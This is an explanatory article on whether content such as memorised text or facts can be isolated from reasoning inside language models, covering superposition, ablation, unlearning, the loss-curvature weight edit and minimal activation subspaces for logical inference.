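# Whether learned content can be isolated from reasoning in language models

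## What it means to isolate content in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the predictions fit an enormous body of writing. In the process, the model learns particular things, or content, such as the capital of France, the wording of a much-copied software licence, the outline of virology, and a habit of refusing certain requests. The same weights also carry out whatever reasoning the model does, such as adding numbers or chaining one fact to another, and nothing in the design of an ordinary model keeps content and reasoning separate. Isolating content means confining it to some part of the network, so that an engineer can remove it or switch it off and it no longer affects the answers, while the rest of the model works as before.

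People want to isolate content in a language model for different reasons. A developer may want a model that is good at biology but doesn't know how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A person may want their address removed from a model, and a publisher may want its text removed. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) cites evidence that models recite training passages word for word often enough to matter for copyright and privacy. Facts also go out of date, and correcting one should not require retraining the whole model. Training can also accidentally instil behaviours that a developer would like to contain, such as a tendency to flatter the user. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) counts the absence of sensitive information and harmful capabilities among the safety properties that depend on a network's internal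 mechanisms, which ordinary training ignores because it uses only inputs and outputs.

An attempt at isolation can remove too much, so that a model used as a biology tutor loses its knowledge of biology, or too little, so that a differently worded question still elicits the hazardous knowledge.

### How a transformer handles text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. The open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for showing non-experts the inside of such models. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers in small models and thousands or tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers,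 each of which revises them.

The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added, and it does no processing of its own. Each layer "reads" from the stream by measuring how far the vector points in certain directions, and "writes" to it by adding a new vector. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

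Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head reads information from the vector at one token and adds it to vectors only at later tokens. Each head uses a small share of the available directions, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can use entirely separate directions and never interact. The MLP works on one position at a time and typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron measures the stream along its own reading direction and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. It then adds its own writing direction to the stream, scaled by the function's output. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model's next token comes from those scores.

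### Directions, subspaces and a small example

Layers communicate by reading and writing along directions, so most proposals for isolating content concern directions. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Two directions are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, so reading along one does not pick up anything written along the other. A subspace contains every vector that can be made by combining a given set of directions, just as movements along the north-south and east-west directions can together reach any point on a floor. Projecting a vector onto a subspace keeps only the part that lies inside it, like the shadow cast on that floor by a light directly overhead.

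Suppose a residual stream has three dimensions and holds the vector h = (2, 1, 2), with some piece of content lying along the first axis. A later component that reads along r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Projecting out the content leaves (0, 1, 2), and the reading drops to 0.8, so the component was using the content, whatever other purpose it served. Another component that reads along (0, 1, 0) gets 1 both before and after the deletion, because its direction is orthogonal to the content.

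The loss of 1.2 is the strength of the content, 2, times the overlap between the two directions, 0.6. This holds generally. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey of the field, splits any linear reading into a signal, which comes from the feature being read, and cross-talk, which is the sum of every other feature's strength times its overlap with the reading direction. There is also a remainder for whatever the list of features leaves out. Deleting content removes its share of the cross-talk from every reader that overlaps with it, and some of those readers may depend on that share.

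When content spans several directions, a matrix U holds them as orthogonal columns of length one. The part of h inside the subspace they span is UUᵀh, and the part outside is h − UUᵀh. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) first subtract μ, the average activation over neutral text. Keeping only the subspace turns h into μ + UUᵀ(h − μ), and deleting it gives μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ), where I is the identity matrix. Deletion therefore sets the part of h inside the subspace to its average value instead of zero.

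Orthogonality at one layer does not guarantee isolation at the next. Suppose the next layer in our example contains a neuron that reads the first axis and adds its value to the second. The vector becomes (2, 3, 2), and the component that reads along (0, 1, 0), which previously received no content, now gets 3, of which 2 is content. Deleting the first axis at this point leaves (0, 3, 2), so the component still gets 3. Deleting it one layer earlier would have reduced the reading to 1. Any claim that some content occupies a subspace is therefore a claim about a particular layer, and researchers have to check what the later layers do with that content.

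### Three places where content might sit

The example concerned an activation subspace, a set of directions in the space of the model's internal vectors. Kean and Boix-Adsera, for instance, worked with two directions out of 4,096 at one layer of Qwen3-8B. Engineers delete an activation subspace at every token while the model runs, which leaves the weights unchanged. Shi and colleagues point out that this is a serious limitation once other people hold the weights, because those people can run the model without the deletion.

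A weight subspace lies in a weight matrix, which is a sum of simple pieces that each read along one direction and write along another. An editor can set some of these pieces to zero. Merullo and colleagues do this with the MLP matrices of a language model. They rank the pieces by curvature, roughly how sharply the model's error rises when the weights are disturbed along that piece, and remove those with the lowest curvature. In the small example, the equivalent edit would change the component's reading direction from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0, 0.8, 0). The component would then read 0.8, as it did after the deletion, but the vector would still be (2, 1, 2), and every other component that reads the first axis would still read the 2.

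The remaining option is to dedicate a set of parameters to the content and later zero them or switch them off. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training scheme in which examples of the unwanted subject cannot update the parameters that the model is meant to keep. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a similar scheme that moves hazardous knowledge into removable "experts", the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of them for each token. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) assigns each source of training text its own subset of neurons from a common pool. Unlike subspaces, which researchers look for in a finished model, dedicated parameters have to be set up during training. Even then, their output goes into the same residual stream as everything else, and other layers can learn to use it.

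### Superposition

So far we have assumed that each piece of content has its own directions, but there may not be enough directions for that. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more properties of text than that.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data to see what happens when features (distinct properties of the input) outnumber dimensions. One network had only two dimensions in which to store five features. When most features were present most of the time, it stored only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a regular pentagon.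 Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The features overlap, so a reading of one picks up some of the others. This overlap is tolerable when features are rare, because two that overlap seldom occur together and a nonlinear function such as the ReLU can filter out small amounts of noise.

The pentagon also shows that, under superposition, removing one feature damages the others even when its direction is known exactly. Projecting out that direction leaves each of the two neighbouring features, 72 degrees away, with about 90% of the reading along its own direction. The two on the far side, at 144 degrees, keep about 35%.

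Real models have many more dimensions than a plane, and the number of *almost* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues show that the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least d(d − m)/m. With 4,096 dimensions and ten times as many features, the typical overlap can be as low as about 0.015. At that level, deleting one direction barely affects an unrelated feature.

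This offers little reassurance, for two reasons. First, a subject area is likely to need many directions, and deleting 400 dimensions out of 4,096 removes about a tenth of the squared length of a randomly chosen direction. Second, the overlaps are unlikely to be random. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that a model may place related things in a shared subspace because they are related, as with the days of the week, whose order the model has to represent. If that is right, deleting content is most likely to damage closely related content, which is often what one most wants to keep. For example, removing virology might also remove immunology, which would limit the model's usefulness.

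The weights show the same crowding. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer and measured the direct connections from each token to each possible next token. The strongest connection from "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection only makes predictions worse. It exists because the model has to fit links among 4,096 tokens into a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Someone editing the model would be misled here if they assumed that large weights reflect what it has learned.

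A neuron that responds to two unrelated things is weaker evidence of superposition than it looks. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that lie on separate neuron axes. If both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but their directions are still orthogonal and an editor could separate them perfectly. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy networks generalise, and researchers still dispute how much superposition large models have.

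### Ablation, patching and unlearning

Researchers test what depends on a component or a direction by switching it off and seeing what stops working, a method called ablation. The simplest form sets the value to zero, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) slightly prefers setting it to its average over a dataset, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Ablation can make an important component look dispensable because models contain backups. When researchers disable certain attention heads, other heads that normally stay idle take over part of the work. The same paper cites a study in which these backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

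Activation patching is more targeted. It needs two similar prompts and three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its internal values.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which normally gives "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one internal value with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied value contains information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The choice of prompts determines what the test can detect. Copying from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model keeps track of the language, but nothing about landmarks.

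The direction of copying also matters. Copying a value from a working run into a broken one tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying from a broken run into a working one tests whether the behaviour needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If an answer requires both A and B, restoring A alone won't bring the answer back, even though A is necessary. When either one is enough, the answer survives breaking A, even though A is sufficient.

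The goal of unlearning is to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data (the forget set) while keeping what it learned from the rest (the retain set). Engineers can try to reach this goal by training the model further, deleting a subspace of its weights, or switching off parameters set aside for the purpose. The standard is demanding, and a model that merely declines to discuss a subject does not meet it.

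### Locatable, removable alone, without influence

Discussions of isolation often conflate three claims about a piece of learned content, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The content is *locatable* if someone can identify the components or directions that hold it. It is *removable alone* if deleting it there leaves the model's other abilities intact. It is *without influence on other answers* if no other output depends on it, whether through the usual route or through a copy that the deletion missed.

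In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, a user copies the layer-20 vector at the token "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt, and the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris. The fact can therefore be located in this vector. But applying the unembedding step directly to the vector, to see which words it is closest to, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Deleting the vector would remove the country along with the city, and no doubt other information about the tower, so locating the fact here is not enough to remove it alone.

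More targeted removal can isolate content better. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched four models for small sets of attention heads and neurons that serve one kind of fact, such as the country a landmark is in, in one question format. In a representative case, deleting such a set for countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy on those facts in the targeted format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. The removal was fairly clean, since accuracy on other facts in the same format, and on the same facts in other formats, changed by at most 8%.

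Deleting what a model uses to answer an open question about the Eiffel Tower also leaves the fact in the model, which may still answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Elhelo and colleagues found that letting a model reason in writing before it answered recovered much of what the deletion had removed. A model edited this way could fail when asked where the tower is, yet still use the fact that it is in Paris when asked which river a visitor would see from the top. This hardly matters for trivia, but it is the main concern when the content is a step in making a weapon.

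### Three views of how models store content

Researchers disagree about how much isolation to expect. Their disagreement is smaller than it sounds, partly because they have studied different kinds of content.

One view is that training already partly separates content from reasoning. When Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature components of a model's weights, the model largely stopped reciting memorised text but kept its general logical reasoning, though it got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts. Kean and Boix-Adsera impaired reasoning instead. Deleting one or two directions at a middle layer reduced logical inference to about chance but largely spared factual questions and multiplication.

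Others hold that content and reasoning share mechanisms. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small models on addition and on two-step questions about people, with a few deliberately wrong answers mixed in. The models memorised the wrong answers but still computed the right ones internally. When the researchers erased the intermediate step of the two-step questions, the models also got worse at recalling the memorised answers. This suggests that memorisation relies on reasoning, and that editing either one also changes the other.

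The third view is that separation is possible, but only if training enforces it. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) argues theoretically, using a simple two-layer network, that ordinary training on natural text tends to store memorised passages in an entangled form that is harder to unlearn, even when a separable form is available. Researchers who take this view control which parameters each kind of data can change during training, so they must decide in advance what they might later want to remove.

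## Removing memorised text from the weights while logical reasoning survives

The best evidence from weights that training already separates content from reasoning is an edit published in October 2025 by Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The edit stopped most recitation of memorised text but spared logical reasoning. It relied on the curvature of the loss, a general property of the weights, and needed no list of passages to remove.

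### Loss curvature

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If moving the weights a distance s in some direction raises the loss by ½λs², then λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if λ is 100, but by only 0.0005 if λ is 0.1. A matrix called the Hessian holds the curvature for every direction.

Earlier research looked at one training example at a time. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy proposed measuring how far a network has memorised an example by the curvature of the loss around it. A memorised answer depends on exact weight settings, so a slight change destroys it and the loss on that example rises sharply. This seems to imply that someone editing the weights should look for memorised text in the most sharply curved directions.

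Merullo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by averaging over many examples. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, each along its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the other 999. The average curvature along each of these directions is 0.1. A direction that every passage uses, perhaps one that helps match verbs to their subjects, might have a curvature of only 2 for each passage, but its average is also 2, 20 times higher. Averaging therefore places memorised text in the flat directions and shared mechanisms in the curved ones.

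The argument works only if different memorised examples use different directions. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) cites evidence that they do, but says that word-for-word memorisation in language models may involve other mechanisms.

### The K-FAC edit

Nobody can compute the full Hessian of a large model. A single weight matrix of 4,000 by 11,000 has 44 million weights, and its Hessian would have almost 2 quadrillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, estimates it from two much smaller matrices. For a weight matrix W, the edit has five steps:

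1. Run the model on ordinary text (Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens) and record each vector a that enters W. The average of aaᵀ is the activation covariance A.
2. Work backwards from the loss to find the gradient g at W's output, which gives the loss's sensitivity to small changes there. The average of ggᵀ is the gradient covariance G. The loss in this step uses tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, so the text needs no labels.
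3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. Those of A are orthogonal input directions v_j, and each eigenvalue μ_j is the average squared strength of the input along v_j. Those of G are output directions u_i, and each eigenvalue λ_i is the average squared sensitivity along u_i.
4. Rewrite the weights in terms of these directions, as C = U_GᵀWU_A. The entry C_ij is the strength with which W turns input along v_j into output along u_i.
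5. Rank the pairs by λ_iμ_j, which is K-FAC's estimate of their curvature. Keep pairs from the top until they hold a chosen share of the total, set the other entries of C to zero, and convert the result back into a weight matrix.

For example, if the eigenvalues are 3 and 1 for G and 4 and 1 for A, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. To keep 60% of the curvature, the edit keeps only the entry in C whose product is 12 and removes the other three. The ranking doesn't depend on the size of an entry, so the edit can delete a large one if the model seldom uses it on ordinary text.

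Merullo and colleagues worked mainly with OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data is public. They edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. Before any edit, at the input to layer 22's MLP, memorised text activated the half of the directions with the lowest curvature 23.1% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the tenth with the highest curvature 26% more strongly.

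### Recitation before and after the edit

Merullo and colleagues mainly tested whether the model, given 64 tokens of a memorised passage, produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested 512 historical quotations, for which the model had to supply the last eight tokens. They compared their edit with BalancedSubnet (BSN), an unlearning method that uses a list of memorised passages to learn which MLP weights to switch off, and with SVD truncation, a simpler way of trimming weights. BSN's list came from the same corpus as the test passages but did not include them, and none of the methods had used the quotations.

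| | Original model | K-FAC | BSN | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recitation, training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Exact recitation, unseen quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 | 22.49 |

BSN suppressed passages like those on its list but left most of the quotations intact. K-FAC suppressed both, which suggests that different kinds of memorised passages occupy the same region of the weights.

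The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose by a fifth. The model edited with BSN had slightly higher perplexity, but its ranking of the most likely next tokens stayed closer to the original model's.

Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. If an edit left each token with an independent 95% chance of being right, only 9% of 48-token passages would remain exact, compared with 66% of eight-token quotations. Small per-token errors are therefore a less plausible explanation for the fall to 16.1% on the quotations than for the fall to 3.4% on the passages. A looser score, which allows changes to a quarter of the tokens, gives 8.8% for the passages and 23.8% for the quotations, so near-copies mostly disappeared too.

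The memorised text may still be in the weights. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the average stretch of exact recitation grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have fully removed any memory, and they expect memorised text to resurface after further training. The edited model can still continue the preamble to the US Constitution, perhaps because so many documents quote it that the directions involved are no longer flat.

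### A spectrum from recitation to logic

Merullo and colleagues then ran the edited model on standard benchmarks.

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions (the source is in the prompt) | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions (the fact must come from the weights) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the edit lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model answered without a source text, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant article. The edit mainly damaged the model's recall of facts, and the model could still use facts given in the prompt.

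One school-level mathematics problem asks how many sheep Seattle, Charleston and Toulouse have together if Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models gave word-for-word identical answers up to the final sum. Both worked out that Charleston has 4 × 20 = 80 and Toulouse has 2 × 80 = 160, then wrote 20 + 80 + 160. The original model correctly gave the total as 260, while the edited model gave 220.

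Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the study, compares this to how people rely on memorised multiplication tables. On that reading, the model kept its reasoning but lost stored arithmetic facts. Merullo and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the flat directions contain precise mechanisms for calculation that the model rarely needs for ordinary text. The sheep problem can't distinguish between these explanations because either loss would produce the same wrong total.

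The edit did large damage to arithmetic. Accuracy on GSM8K, the benchmark that contains the sheep problem, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%, and accuracy on a test of counting objects in a list fell from 62.4% to 39.6%. If adding numbers is a form of reasoning, the edit removed some reasoning along with the recitation. BSN suppressed recitation with less damage to arithmetic, keeping GSM8K accuracy at 61.0%, but it also left many more quotations intact.

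The logic scores also need care, because a model that was guessing before the edit can keep its score by guessing afterwards. On a test of formal fallacies, where a coin flip gets 50%, accuracy went from 54.0% to 52.0%. That counts as keeping 96% of the original score, but there was little ability to lose. The results are more convincing on puzzles about who is lying, where the score went from 82.4% to 82.8%, and on puzzles about the order of five objects, where it stayed at 40.4%, twice the rate of guessing. The figure of 106% comes from Boolean expressions, where accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. I would not read much into that, because it is a gain of 12 questions out of 250.

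Even the convincing results show only that logic can survive without most recitation, and leave open whether recitation can survive without logic. Kean and Boix-Adsera came closer to testing the reverse by deleting a logic subspace, which mostly preserved performance on factual questions, though they worked on activations in different models.

### Rare facts

Among facts, the edit did most harm to those that probably appear least often in the training data. Accuracy on the largest city of a country barely changed, while accuracy on the chief executive of a company fell by 78% relative to the original model. (The ordering by frequency is approximate, since Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier model with different training data.)

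This pattern follows from the averaging argument, because a fact that few texts use looks flat for the same reason as a memorised passage. The edit therefore separates what the model uses often from what it uses rarely, which only partly matches the division between reasoning and content. This seriously limits its use for removing copied text while keeping specialist knowledge.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, derive a version of this problem in a simple linear model. The model learns from n examples with r useful features and d noise features that each have a variance of 1. A useful feature becomes mixed with the noise if its variance is below 1 + √(d/(n − r)). With 100 noise features and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. Cutting the weakest directions therefore removes part of a useful feature with a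 variance of 1.4, even though it is stronger than any single noise feature.

### Trimming weights without measuring curvature

Singular value decomposition (SVD) also splits a weight matrix into simple pieces. It ranks the pieces by their strength in the matrix, and truncation drops the weakest. This method uses no text or gradients, yet on the 7B model it suppressed recitation nearly as well as K-FAC, with slightly lower perplexity.

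K-FAC had a clearer advantage over SVD in two other tests. On the 1B version of OLMo-2, it cut recitation of the quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for SVD. Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its images, which it could learn only by memorising them. Both edits reduced its use of the false labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, but it then gave the correct label for 66.5% of those images after the K-FAC edit and 58.9% after SVD. Curvature therefore seems to help, but the main fall in recitation on the 7B model does not depend on it.

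Earlier work used SVD truncation to improve models. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) truncated selected MLP matrices in GPT-J, an older open model, and raised its accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.1% to 24.0% without retraining. On many of the questions that the model got right only after truncation, it had originally answered with a common word such as "the" or "of".

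Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, offered an explanation for why reasoning can survive the removal. After "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B gave "the" a probability of 49.9% and "Spain" 7.9%. Truncating its MLP weights lowered "the" to 2.7% and raised "Spain" to 30.0%. They also trained a two-layer transformer to recall a token from earlier in its input, but replaced the right answer with a meaningless token half the time. Deleting the second MLP raised the probability of the right answer to about 98%. The MLP had learned to produce the meaningless token, while attention had learned to find the right one.

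This supports the view that training separates habits from reasoning, but the practical gains were uneven. On GSM8K, truncation raised Phi-3's accuracy from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With the standard eight examples, Phi-3's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 56.0% to 53.8%.

Sharma and colleagues found that truncation helped rare facts most, whereas the K-FAC edit hurt them most. One likely reason is that Sharma and colleagues chose the matrix, layer and amount of truncation that gave the most right answers on a validation set, while Merullo and colleagues looked for an edit that stopped recitation but kept the model coherent.

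That search also weakens the claim that K-FAC finds memorised text without labels. Merullo and colleagues tried combinations of up to three layers and kept between 60% and 90% of the curvature, and they needed known memorised passages to tell which settings worked. They therefore relied on labelled examples to choose which matrices to edit, though they used curvature to rank the directions inside each matrix.

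Recitation can also fall after an edit that leaves the MLP weights unchanged. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2-XL, choosing heads the model did not need to predict Wikipedia text. The number of passages it recited fell from 5,590 to 315, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Switching off the same number of heads at random cut recitation further, to 140 passages, but perplexity rose to 146.82. A fall in recitation is therefore weak evidence that the text was stored in the part of the model that was edited. The abilities the model keeps are more informative, so the benchmark results matter more to Merullo and colleagues' case than the drop to 3.4%.

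### Tests of the curvature argument in 2026

Bernstein and colleagues repeated part of the work in much smaller networks, where they could compute the curvature of each layer exactly instead of using K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. In the first layer, keeping only the roughly 45 most curved directions preserved nearly all the accuracy on photographs, while the network classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, the same procedure did not separate performance on photographs from performance on noise images at any setting.

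The data used to measure curvature mattered too. In a second classifier, 10% of the photographs had wrong labels. The most curved directions favoured the correct labels when Bernstein and colleagues measured curvature across the whole network using only correctly labelled photographs, but this separation broke down when they included the mislabelled ones. This is probably less of a problem for a language model if most of the text sampled for K-FAC is not memorised, but the split between content and reasoning still depends partly on the sample.

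Their test on small transformers was more encouraging. These models had first learned to solve new regression problems from examples in the prompt, then partly lost the ability as they memorised the training problems. Removing flat directions from one MLP restored about half of the lost ability. The same edit to the attention layer in that block made performance worse.

*CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) left the original weights in place and trained a change to add to them, restricted to directions where K-FAC estimated low curvature. On two unlearning benchmarks, this suppressed the target material while keeping performance on the rest close to that of a model retrained from scratch without that material. If general abilities depended heavily on these low-curvature directions, the change should have done more damage.

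This is compatible with the harm that Merullo and colleagues' edit did to factual recall and arithmetic, because the two edits differ in size. Under the approximations of Xiao and colleagues, a change ΔW to one matrix raises the loss on the text to be preserved by at most ½κ‖ΔW‖², where κ is the highest curvature among the permitted directions and ‖ΔW‖ is the size of the change. Doubling the change therefore quadruples the limit. Setting every flat component to zero can be a very large change, and Bernstein and colleagues point out that curvature measured at one point may not describe the loss after a change that large. Small changes along flat directions may therefore be safe even if those directions contain things the model needs.

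Merullo and colleagues tested two sizes of a single model family, so it is uncertain how far their results extend to other language models. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared other methods of suppressing memorised text on several models and found that no method was best on every model, either at suppressing that text or at leaving other text intact.

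## Small activation subspaces that carry reasoning, and whether they are real

The loss-curvature edit removed recitation from the weights and left logic mostly intact. In September 2026, Kean and Boix-Adsera tried to isolate reasoning instead. They searched the activations for the smallest subspace that a model needs for logical inference, then checked what else the model lost when they deleted it. The subspace had two dimensions in one model and one in another. But a small subspace can look important for reasons that have little to do with how the model normally reasons.

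### The minimal viable subspace method

The first step is to choose a layer and a rank k, the number of dimensions in the subspace. At every token, the method then replaces the residual stream vector h with μ + UUᵀ(h − μ), which sets everything outside the subspace to its average value. The remaining layers run normally on the result.

Gradient descent then adjusts U over 1,600 steps so that the restricted model's next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt match the original model's. The search requires prompts but no correct answers, because it only tries to match the original model's output. Kean and Boix-Adsera repeated the search for several ranks at 15 depths each in Qwen3-8B (36 layers) and Gemma-4-12B (48 layers). The minimal viable subspace at a layer is the smallest one they found that preserves performance on the task. To delete that subspace, they reused the same U.

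The search can miss smaller solutions, so the rank it finds is only an upper bound, and a failed search is poor evidence that the reasoning needs more dimensions. In Qwen, one coordinate of the residual stream carries 99.98% of the variance from layer 6 onwards, and the search stalled at layers 6 to 14. Forcing two coordinates to stay in the subspace cut the mismatch at layer 6 from about 0.67 to 0.0034 (zero is a perfect match).

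### The syllogism test

Each test item gives a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and the model answers 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. For example, a desk that is cool must be pink, and this desk is pink, so it must be cool. That argument is invalid, because the desk could be pink for some other reason. There are four basic forms:

| Form (rule: if A, then B) | Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
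|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | A | B | Yes |
| Modus tollens | Not B | Not A | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | B | A | No |
| Denying the antecedent | Not A | Not B | No |

Kean and Boix-Adsera also used a negated version of each rule ("if A, then not B"), which makes eight forms. They combined these with 48 sets of content, 14 sentence templates and two vocabularies (English words and pronounceable nonwords). They removed 32 items in which a noun and a verb shared a stem, which left 10,720. The search used English items from 11 of the templates. The tests used new content, the three remaining templates, and nonwords.

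The number of dimensions needed to preserve performance on the task fell with depth. Two were enough at layer 22 of Qwen, and one was enough at layer 21 of Gemma. The table gives accuracy at those layers, averaged over the two models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Syllogisms | Original model | Only the subspace kept | Subspace deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content | 99% | 99% | 51% |
| Held-out templates | 97% | 96% | 50% |
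| Nonwords | 97% | 96% | 51% |

Deleting the subspace had little effect on the model's performance on factual questions, recalling words from a list, single-digit multiplication, or a text version of the Stroop task, in which the model must report the ink colour of a colour word. It also barely changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. Keeping only the subspace reduced performance on the four control tasks to chance or below.

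The informative result is that deleting just two of 4,096 dimensions reduced performance on logic to chance. Removing any two dimensions would usually do little harm, so it is unsurprising that most tasks survived. It is also unsurprising that the control tasks failed when only the subspace remained, since one or two numbers per token can hardly convey the content of a biology question.

The controls also vary in how well they can detect damage. On two-option factual questions, Qwen originally scored 80.5% and Gemma 85.1%. These scores are averages over 59 sets of questions, only three of which are about logic. If accuracy on those three fell from 80% to 50%, the average would drop by only about 1.5 points. Both models scored 100% on word recall, so that control could have detected even slight damage.

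The experiment separates syllogisms from factual recall much better than it separates logic from other abstract reasoning. The two controls closest to reasoning gave the least reassuring results. One is multi-step deduction about invented categories, such as whether Hannah is a "snick" if she is a "blint" and all blints are snicks. Qwen originally scored 73.6% and Gemma 98.9%. Deleting the subspace affected performance, and so did keeping only the subspace. The other control is completing a matrix of digits, on which Qwen originally scored 54.0% and Gemma 69.2%. Qwen could barely do this task even before the deletion, so its score afterward is uninformative.

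### Inference or verdict

The subspace may hold the result of the inference instead of the computation that produces it. Kean and Boix-Adsera trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a layer's activations whether an argument was valid. In Qwen, the probes were nearly perfect by layer 21, one layer before the two-dimensional subspace was enough, so the model may have finished reasoning by then. Its answer is either 1 or 2, and one direction is enough to encode that choice. Deleting that direction would reduce accuracy to guessing even if the computation in earlier layers were intact. The timing in Gemma is weaker evidence for this explanation, because the probes became nearly perfect only at layer 24, three layers after the subspace was enough.

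One control rules out the simplest version of this objection, that the subspace just selects the token "1" or "2", at layer 22 of Qwen. Kean and Boix-Adsera asked the same factual questions with the options labelled 1 and 2, and then A and B. After they deleted the logic subspace at layer 22, the model could still answer factual questions with 1 or 2. At the last layer they tested, the deletion reduced accuracy with the digit labels to 0% but had no effect with the letter labels, so the subspace there evidently does control which digit the model outputs.

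The subspace might still hold a more abstract verdict, such as "this follows". The tests with held-out templates and nonwords can't rule this out, because the verdict on an argument doesn't depend on its words. Multi-step deduction can't rule it out either, since it would suffer whether the model lost the verdict or the ability to infer. When Kean and Boix-Adsera plotted activations inside two-dimensional logic subspaces, Qwen's points separated by validity, as a stored verdict would predict, but Gemma's clustered by argument form. A better test would be to delete the subspace and ask the model to state what follows from the premises. A stored verdict of "valid" would be little help with that task, so a large drop in performance would suggest that the subspace contributes to the inference itself.

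Other evidence makes the verdict explanation plausible. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent a judgement separately from the words used to express it. For instance, they asked whether a proposed answer was correct, and then whether the same answer was incorrect. They subtracted the internal vectors for the same input under the two instructions to find the change due to the instruction. These changes were concentrated in a few directions, typically eight, which they removed from a linear readout of the model's judgement.

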